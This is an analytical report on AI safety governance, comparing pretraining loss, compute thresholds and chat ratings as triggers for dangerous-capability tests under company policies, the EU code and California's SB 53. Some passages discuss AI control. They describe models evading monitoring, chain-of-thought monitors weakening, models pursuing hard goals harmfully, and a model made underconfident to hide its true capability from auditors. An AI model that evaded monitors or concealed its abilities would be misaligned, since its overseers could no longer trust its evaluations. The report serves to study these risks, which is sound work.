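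METR's November tests included some of that less tidy work. In one test, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most benchmarks in the index have answers that a computer can check, so a rising ECI could keep predicting long time horizons on checkable tasks without showing when models become good at choosing what to research.

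## Pretraining loss as a shared limit: the OpenAI and Anthropic exchange of late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, and it requires neither benchmarks nor voters. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and several objections.

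*OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the proposal as partly a response to the news that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. METR had also estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, probably because AI was doing more of it. Both companies feared that AI would soon improve itself without human oversight.

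Pachocki wants companies to stop at an agreed loss until they can monitor their models better, rather than use loss only to trigger further tests. His proposal therefore depends on the threshold claim, that a particular value of an easily measured metric corresponds to a particular level of danger.

### How to calculate loss

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. If the model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, then

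loss = −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.2) / 3 = 0.80

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is about 2.2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

Calculating a model's loss takes little compute, and developers can do it on any text the model hasn't seen. They can do it as soon as pretraining ends, before the model can hold a conversation and long before anyone could vote on its answers.

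### Pachocki's figures and the proposed limit

Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, better prediction is the main source of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, it calculates the measure on some of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. The losses below are Pachocki's, mostly as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct token.

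| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Further transformative abilities expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The change in probability looks small next to the change in what the models can do. Anyone who saw only the first two rows would have had no obvious way to know that a model at 0.76 would solve famous open problems. Pachocki himself says he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

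He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

In the essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki had explained why that method needs a successor. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the written reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But the reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. Better pretraining has also made models much more capable without written reasoning, and a developer that reads only the reasoning would miss those capabilities. Lower loss could therefore make models harder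 to monitor as well as more capable, which is a reason to base a limit on loss in particular.

### How fast loss is falling

OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and by about 0.156 per year after it, roughly seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

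At the faster pace, going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 11 months, and a further drop of 0.07, to the middle of Pachocki's window, takes another five. At the earlier pace, those two steps would take more than nine years. A limit at 0.70 could therefore affect companies within months.

During the slow period, loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then hardly changed for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. The trend line before February 2026 therefore averages an early drop with a long plateau, and the later line is based on less than a year of releases.

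There are reasons to be cautious about the data. Cotra and colleagues discuss what further data would help interpret the trend. OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of code for the test, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The blog doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the figures for the change.

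The effect could be large. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the total uncertainty, and GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would have been about 0.86 with the old tokenizer. That difference equals two years of progress at the earlier pace, so the tokenizer change may account for part of the plateau. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

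### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's loss curve, though companies rarely publish theirs. His main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

He compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the figures:

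| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the AECI rose by 22 points. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models gained 15.7 AECI points a year. At that rate, 22 points is about 17 months of progress, and the 10-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet is almost eight months. A company could have made both gains without approaching a limit on loss.

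GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet o3 scored 12 AECI points higher, so ranking by loss would have put the two models in the wrong order. Part of the explanation is in Pachocki's essay, where he says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Loss therefore doesn't reflect the long reasoning that gave o1 and o3 much of their advantage.

According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, so it isn't neutral and outsiders can't fully check its scores. But for the most important comparison, Epoch AI's public index also places o3 (147) above GPT-4.5 (137).

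Kaplan's examples also cover a narrow range. The four OpenAI losses lie within 0.028 of each other, while the models that produced the mathematical results were more than 0.11 below GPT-4.5. When losses are this similar, differences in later training are bound to matter more, just as chat ratings are of little use for comparing models with nearly equal ratings. Lower loss probably goes with greater ability across OpenAI's whole series, but a shared trend over time could produce much of that link, and a company still couldn't use it to decide where to set the limit.

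### Different scales and ways to game them

Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. A limit of 0.70 at OpenAI would have no fixed equivalent at Anthropic.

Tokenizers add to the problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Imagine a passage of code for which the negative logarithms add up to 90 for both companies' models. If OpenAI's tokenizer makes 100 tokens of it and Anthropic's makes 125, the losses are

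90 / 100 = 0.90 and 90 / 125 = 0.72

although the two models predict the passage equally well. The Anthropic model would appear to have passed the level of the mathematical breakthroughs.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens is a simple solution to this problem. In reply to the criticism, OpenAI staff said that adjusting the figures would not be hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build one test set for all the leading companies. That set would have to stay secret, since a model trained on the code in it would predict that code unusually well.

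Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Kaplan warns that a company could change its measured loss by arranging training or formatting the evaluation differently. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, which auditors would catch at once, of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable.

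A company could hide its model's true loss by making the model slightly underconfident. If the model gave every correct token a probability 10% lower than it otherwise would, its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 0.865, barely better than GPT-4.5, although its first choice of token would usually stay the same. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out any hidden ability.

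Critics disagree about how serious this is. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, expects that companies could easily raise perplexity with little harm to the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thinks most other metrics would be easier to game. Chat ratings are one example, since a company can lower them just by making its answers shorter, while changing the loss requires interfering with training or with the measurement itself.

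### Whether a cap would make training safer

Kaplan's third objection is that if companies can't lower their loss any further, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path".

Pachocki's September essay partly supports that worry. He writes that when developers train a well-behaved model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good intentions to achieve them. But he also writes that better pretraining weakens chain-of-thought monitoring. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of progress is harder to oversee. More reinforcement learning may produce more models that pursue goals in harmful ways, while more pretraining may make such behaviour harder to see. Neither company has published a measurement that compares the two risks, and oaoage reports that Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

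A cap could also fail to slow the most worrying kind of progress. Larsen and colleagues think a company may already be able to build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models with later training alone. That system could then probably build even more capable systems despite the cap.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also lists among Anthropic's concerns that companies could keep inventing better training methods while the cap held. If the companies later lifted the cap, or one of them broke it, they could apply all the stored-up improvements at once. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues would add a limit on research into pretraining methods, but they still favour the original proposal because even a temporary delay gives people time to improve safety.

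Enforcement is unsettled too. Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has crossed the limit. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, but their essay doesn't name an outside verifier either, according to The Rupture Brief.

### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan proposes several measures in place of a single limit. They cover a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and supports placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

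Some of this continues earlier work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

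These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies. A company learns more about whether it needs a better monitor by testing whether a model can evade monitoring than by measuring the model's loss on a sample of code. But such tests take more work than calculating loss, and their results depend on elicitation. An index like the AECI also becomes less precise as models master its benchmarks, whereas loss still has room to fall.

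Nobody knows how much further loss can fall. Some tokens are impossible to predict, such as an arbitrary name that a programmer gives to a variable, so loss has a floor above zero. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable loss if that floor is 0.60, but less than a quarter if it is 0.30. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his proposal. It means that equal drops in loss may not reflect equal gains in ability.

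Several people outside the two companies want to use loss as one measure among others. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and to base limits on. Another METR employee, speaking personally, considered it much better than training compute alone because it also reflects progress from more efficient training methods. Larsen and colleagues would include a limit on loss in a wider system.

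### Loss and ratings beside the danger tests

The main figures in the exchange relate loss to mathematics and general ability. Lorica writes that improvements in loss have also accompanied advances in cybersecurity, but gives no test scores. Pachocki lists "detachment from actionable evaluations" among his metric's weaknesses. We can make a small comparison between the losses and the results of OpenAI's earlier tests for dangerous capabilities. The test scores in the o3 row are for deep research, which used an early version of o3.

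| Model | Loss | Virology troubleshooting | Professional-level hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 41% | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 59% | 13% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 56% | 2% |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 15 points higher in virology, which makes sense because pretraining adds knowledge. But o1 gained 18 points with no change in loss. In hacking, the model with the lowest loss did worst of the three that had scores. If OpenAI had run its expensive tests only on models whose loss had fallen by at least 0.02 since GPT-4o, it would have tested GPT-4.5 and skipped both o1 and o3.

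Chat ratings would have done slightly better than pretraining loss. Voters rated o1 50 points above GPT-4o, so a rule based on ratings could have caught a gain that loss couldn't measure. Both metrics fail on GPT-4.5 and o3, loss because it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, and ratings because voters rarely test the finished model on anything like a long attack.

The October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users called Claude 3.6, is a less dramatic case. Its loss was nearly the same as its predecessor's, while its rating rose by 16 points and its hacking and AI-research scores rose modestly, so the rating at least moved in the same direction as those scores.

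Loss is more useful than ratings when the gain comes from pretraining, because a developer can see it weeks or months before there is a finished model to rate. The developer could then prepare the hacking and biology tests early and restrict staff access until it had the results. A company could also consider a sharp fall in loss when deciding whether to open an early version to its staff, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But to know how large a fall should cause concern, companies would have to publish losses beside hacking and biology scores for the same models, before and after reinforcement learning.

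## What existing safety rules use to decide when to test

None of the five main safety rules in force at the end of 2026 uses helpfulness ratings to decide when a developer must test for dangerous capabilities. The company policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mostly on releases, the calendar and each company's judgement of whether a new model is much more capable than the ones it has already tested. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's law SB 53 use training compute to decide which models they cover.

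### Effective compute in the first company policies

The three companies' first policies used a more mechanical trigger. They called for new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set multiple. If a new model is trained with twice as many operations as the last one, and better methods make each operation three times as productive, effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6.

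| Company | First policy | Growth in effective compute that led to new tests | Time for that growth at 9× a year | Other trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4× | 7.6 months | Every three months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2× | 3.8 months | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6× | 9.8 months | Three months of fine-tuning progress |

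The rate of 9× a year is an illustration from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), made up of a threefold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in methods. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes

ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years

If progress sped up, the tests would come sooner without anyone having to change the rule. A fixed calendar can't do that.

One way to estimate effective compute is from pretraining loss. Suppose that with the old methods, loss falls by 0.02 each time compute doubles. If a new model uses the same compute as an old one but its loss is 0.04 lower, its effective compute is four times as high, because reaching that loss with the old methods would take two doublings.

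An estimate from pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would have shown no growth from GPT-4o to o1. The time limits were meant to catch such gains, but they could be too slow. A six-month limit starting at GPT-4o's release in May 2024 would not have required new tests until November, but OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September. OpenAI's clause about algorithmic breakthroughs suited that case better, although someone had to recognise the breakthrough.

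In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it had cleared and a capability threshold, having decided that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Under that requirement, with tests at every fourfold increase, a model that had just passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 short of the threshold.

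Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current policies don't use multiples of effective compute either. Companies still commonly address when to test, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine company policies that cover how often to evaluate.

### What the company policies require now

Anthropic now decides when to test mainly by the calendar. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, it promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Each report includes capability evaluations for the models it covers. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and accepts a longer interval between reports in return.

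Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. The policy sets no number for "significantly", so much depends on Anthropic's judgement. It also has no separate threshold for hacking, so Anthropic would have to decide how to count a jump in hacking ability like Claude Mythos Preview's.

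The policy also uses general capability in its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross this threshold if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the threshold in July and says it has proved difficult to define.

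OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability ..." and whose risks existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them, and major changes such as publishing a model's weights. Updates and distilled models (usually smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) count only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

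The rule for updates is partly circular, because OpenAI has to measure the updated model's capability before it can know whether the update brought an unexpected gain. The framework doesn't specify how to measure it.

Every covered model takes a set of automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations, that screen directly for dangerous capabilities. A score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or questioning by outside experts. OpenAI says it needs tests that scale because reasoning methods now let it release better models more often and with less training.

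In August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the higher of the framework's two levels. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published later that month, says the company would extend the framework to cover training as well as release. By then OpenAI required monitoring whenever it trained "models of Sol capability or higher" with reinforcement learning or ran evaluations of them that involved tools. This trigger compares models by capability, but it starts monitoring instead of tests. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

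Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to using a general capability score for screening. It calls for a full assessment "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. Later versions of the same model may not need one. After each round of post-training, the company checks for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". It considers where the model came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its "performance on general capability benchmarks", and may also run quick versions of its danger tests. The company does a new full assessment only if the gain could materially weaken the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

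Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. Suppose a company reassesses a model after a gain of five points on the Epoch index, and each update adds two. The company would never reassess the model if it compared each update only with the one before, but comparing with the last fully assessed version would trigger an assessment at the third update, when the total gain reaches six points. This would catch the kind of gradual progress that worried OpenAI with ChatGPT agent.

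But the framework has no fixed figure like the five points in that example. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Similar models under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Companies that sign the code must carry out a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the EU market. During development, they run lighter tests at points they choose, which can depend on time, training compute or how many people have access. After release, they must reassess the model if its abilities change enough to undermine the original assessment. Further training, new tools or more computing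 time for each answer could cause such a change. Companies must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A developer can do less for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. METR's (2025) template for companies preparing a framework under the code has a separate heading for this question. The older model, called the safe reference model, must have completed the full process with an acceptable result or been on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know the older model well enough to make a proper comparison, which in practice usually means having built it.

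The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify in biology but not in hacking. The evidence has to show that:

- the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- its scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

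If the model qualifies for a risk, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update.

The benchmark condition can be strict because it applies to every score. Imagine a new model that is exactly as capable as the old one and takes ten independent benchmarks. If the margin allowed on each is one standard error of the difference, the new model has an 84% chance of staying within it on any one benchmark, and a chance of

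0.84¹⁰ ≈ 17%

of staying within it on all ten. With a margin of two standard errors, the chance is about 79%. The choice of margin therefore decides whether a developer usually has to test a model that is no more dangerous than the last.

The condition can also be too lenient if the benchmarks are too easy. Cybench, for example, would have shown no increase in hacking ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, because both had the maximum score. The code requires up-to-date benchmarks to prevent this, but someone has to keep replacing the old ones.

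Developers also make such comparisons outside the EU process. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on its own practices, calls them relative capability assessments. A developer can show that a new model is broadly weaker than one already considered safe without safeguards. Or it can show that the new model performs about as well as one that safeguards have made safe, and give it similar safeguards. The Forum says either approach is usually enough for models behind the frontier.

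The Forum wants benchmarks for these comparisons to correlate strongly with broader abilities, leave room for better models to score higher, and give consistent results when the wording of a question changes. Its examples include WMDP, SWE-bench and exam-style tests such as MMLU and GPQA. It also lists perplexity on scientific or technical text as an early measure during training.

The Forum warns that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as computer use or extended reasoning, without scoring higher on these benchmarks. ChatGPT agent was one such model. In these cases, the Forum recommends asking experts whether the new ability changes the risk.

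### Helpfulness ratings in the five rules

Chat ratings would easily meet one of the Forum's criteria because they have no maximum, so a better model can always score higher. They do less well on another, correlation with specialised abilities, as the hacking scores of GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models showed. This comparison may not explain why ratings were left out of the five rules, since none of the rules includes a reason.

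Below the AI Act's compute threshold, the European Commission can still apply the extra duties to a model based on factors that include its benchmark results and number of registered users. A popular model may well have high chat ratings, but user numbers measure how many people a failure could affect, not how highly voters rate its answers.

### How the laws count compute

Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to belong in the top category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category despite its compute. If the model stays in the category, it needs the full assessment before release, whether or not it is more capable than the last one.

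California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the release reports.

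SB 53 leaves the choice of tests, and most decisions about when to run them, to the developer's own framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for this law, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for the company's legal duties in California and the EU, says that its Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". So a model below California's threshold can still need the full set of tests under company policy.

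The two laws also describe the count differently. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The AI Act's explanatory text lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another AI model writes), which SB 53 doesn't mention.

This could matter for a model near the line. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens, and a larger model with a trillion parameters wrote 20 trillion of those tokens. The two parts are

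training: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

synthetic data: 2 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.0 × 10²⁵

The total of 1.12 × 10²⁶ is above California's threshold, but the figure for training alone is below it. Both figures are well above the EU threshold.

### Compute as a screening metric

One practical advantage of compute over helpfulness ratings is that a developer can know months ahead that a model will cross a threshold, because it has to plan its computing budget before a large training run. SB 53 makes use of this by covering developers that intend to cross its compute threshold, as well as those that already have. A compute threshold could have required tests of Mythos Preview before Anthropic first gave its staff access.

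Compute is also harder to manipulate than a chat rating. To report less compute, a developer has to train the model less, find more efficient methods or falsify its records. A developer can partly avoid a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, but how well this works depends on whether the count includes the compute used to generate those outputs.

But compute can rank models' capabilities in the wrong order when the models were trained in different ways. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out, was far worse than the deep research model at professional-level hacking. Compute predicted how models ranked on biology knowledge very well in Ren and colleagues' tests, where the models differed hugely in size, but it predicted the leading models' performance poorly in Pimpale and colleagues' tests.

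Anthropic's models provide a test of the legal thresholds. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) quotes this passage in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, and adds that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, which both laws also count.

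California's threshold therefore missed frontier models, unless synthetic data would have put them above it. Kaplan's statement doesn't show that the EU's threshold missed any. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at half of California's threshold and five times the EU's. Kaplan doesn't give a figure for each model, so some could be below both.

The most capable models may still have been above California's threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and that Mythos and Fable could have used more compute. Nesov thinks several Opus models, including Opus 4.6, were probably below the threshold. If so, California's threshold missed a model that was among the best at hacking when it came out, though Anthropic still tested it for dangerous capabilities.

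The thresholds also become less demanding, in terms of ability, each time methods improve. The US government first used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold in an executive order of October 2023. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, then three years later a developer can reach the same ability with

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. Lowering California's figure to 10²⁵ would make up for only about two years of such progress (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years, which suggests that this is a serious problem for any fixed number.

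Legislators could lower the thresholds regularly, but the rules would then cover more companies, many of them with models well behind the frontier. They could instead adopt effective compute, as the first company policies did, but this is much harder to audit than a count of operations because regulators would have to measure improvements in methods that companies keep secret.

backslashN worries about the consequences for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Some proposals assume that countries could safely publish better training methods because only monitored clusters would be powerful enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough for a frontier model, a smaller cluster that nobody monitors might also be enough.

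Outsiders can't easily check how much compute a model used without the developer's records. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates could have wrongly believed that some models exceeded California's threshold.

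## How many dangerous gains a cheap screening rule would miss

If a developer used a cheap metric to decide when to run the full tests, it would skip those tests for some dangerous models. How many depends mainly on how strongly gains in the metric correlate with gains in danger and on how many models the developer tests. The calculation below uses assumed figures because nobody has published enough paired measurements of these gains to estimate the real ones.

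### From a correlation to a share of missed cases

Suppose a developer compares each of 100 new models with its predecessor, and that gains in helpfulness ratings and gains in dangerous capabilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The developer runs the full tests on the 30 models with the largest helpfulness gains. It needs to find the 10 models with the largest gains in dangerous capabilities.

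Measured in standard deviations from the average, a model's cheap gain is

cheap gain = ρ × (gain in danger) + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 30% of a bell curve starts 0.52 standard deviations above the average. The top 10% starts at 1.28, and the models in it average about 1.75.

Take a model with a gain in danger of 1.75 and a correlation of 0.6. Its expected cheap gain is 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05, well above the cutoff. But √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so the model still falls below the cutoff whenever the noise is less than

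(0.52 − 1.05) / 0.8 = −0.66

which happens about 25% of the time. Averaging over the whole top tenth, instead of one typical member, gives 26%. The same method gives the other figures:

| Correlation between gains | Dangerous gains missed when testing 30% of models | Missed when testing 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.1% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 30 tests find five of the ten dangerous models, while testing 30 models at random would find three. At 0.6, they find about seven, and the other tests, about 23, are false alarms. At that correlation, testing 20 more models would find one or two more dangerous ones.

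It is hard to say which row describes chat ratings. Among the nine mid-2024 models in the forecasters' data, Arena rating and Cybench score had a correlation of 0.70, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.93. If gains were correlated just as strongly, testing 30% of models would miss 18% of the dangerous gains, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. The four gains listed from the same data have a correlation of about 0.48, but with only four pairs, the true correlation could be almost anything.

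### When a test is worth its price

A test is worth running when

chance of a dangerous gain × harm avoided > price of the test

Suppose the full tests cost $2 million, about as much as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. Suppose also that a dangerous gain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, and that finding the gain beforehand would prevent half of these catastrophes. The harm avoided is then

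0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $500 million

and the test is worth its price if the chance of a dangerous gain is above 2/500, or 0.4%.

With a correlation of 0.6, a model with an average rise in the cheap metric has a 5.5% chance of a dangerous gain, and testing it is worth about $27 million. Even when the rise is one standard deviation below average, the chance is 0.9% and the test is worth more than twice its price. The developer should skip testing only for the 8% of models with the smallest rises. If the harm avoided were $10 million, testing would be worthwhile only when the chance exceeded 20%, which would limit it to the 16% of models with the largest rises.

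When a harm is rare but very large, a developer can't use a cheap metric to skip testing many models unless the metric is very accurate. With $500 million at stake, a correlation of 0.9 would let the developer skip testing 56% of models, while a correlation of 0.3 would let it skip fewer than one in 10,000.

The price of a test should include the cost of delaying the launch. A model just at the 30% cutoff has an 11% chance of a dangerous gain when the correlation is 0.6, so stopping there makes sense only if each test costs about $57 million. A delay of several weeks could cost a large company that much. But the company would pay the whole cost of the delay and only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe, so it will favour less testing than the public would.

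### What the bell curves leave out

The calculation assumes that equal gains on the screening measure bring equal average gains in dangerous capability, which isn't true if success rates follow an S-curve. If each point of general capability multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, the rate estimated for the Firefox test, a five-point gain raises one model's success rate from 1% to 7% and another's from 20% to 65%. A developer could allow for this by setting a lower trigger for any model whose predecessor already had some success on a dangerous-capability test.

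Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation. If real rating gains have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured gain has a margin of error of 16 points, a true correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.56 in the measured gains. The share of missed cases then rises from 26% to 30%. That share would be higher still with only a few hundred votes for each model.

A model can also become more dangerous after its test if people find better tools for it, as Pimpale and colleagues showed with software repair. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

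Finally, the correlation could fall once developers have a reason to hold their ratings down. An estimate from earlier years would then overstate how well the rule works.

### How well short tests predict full ones

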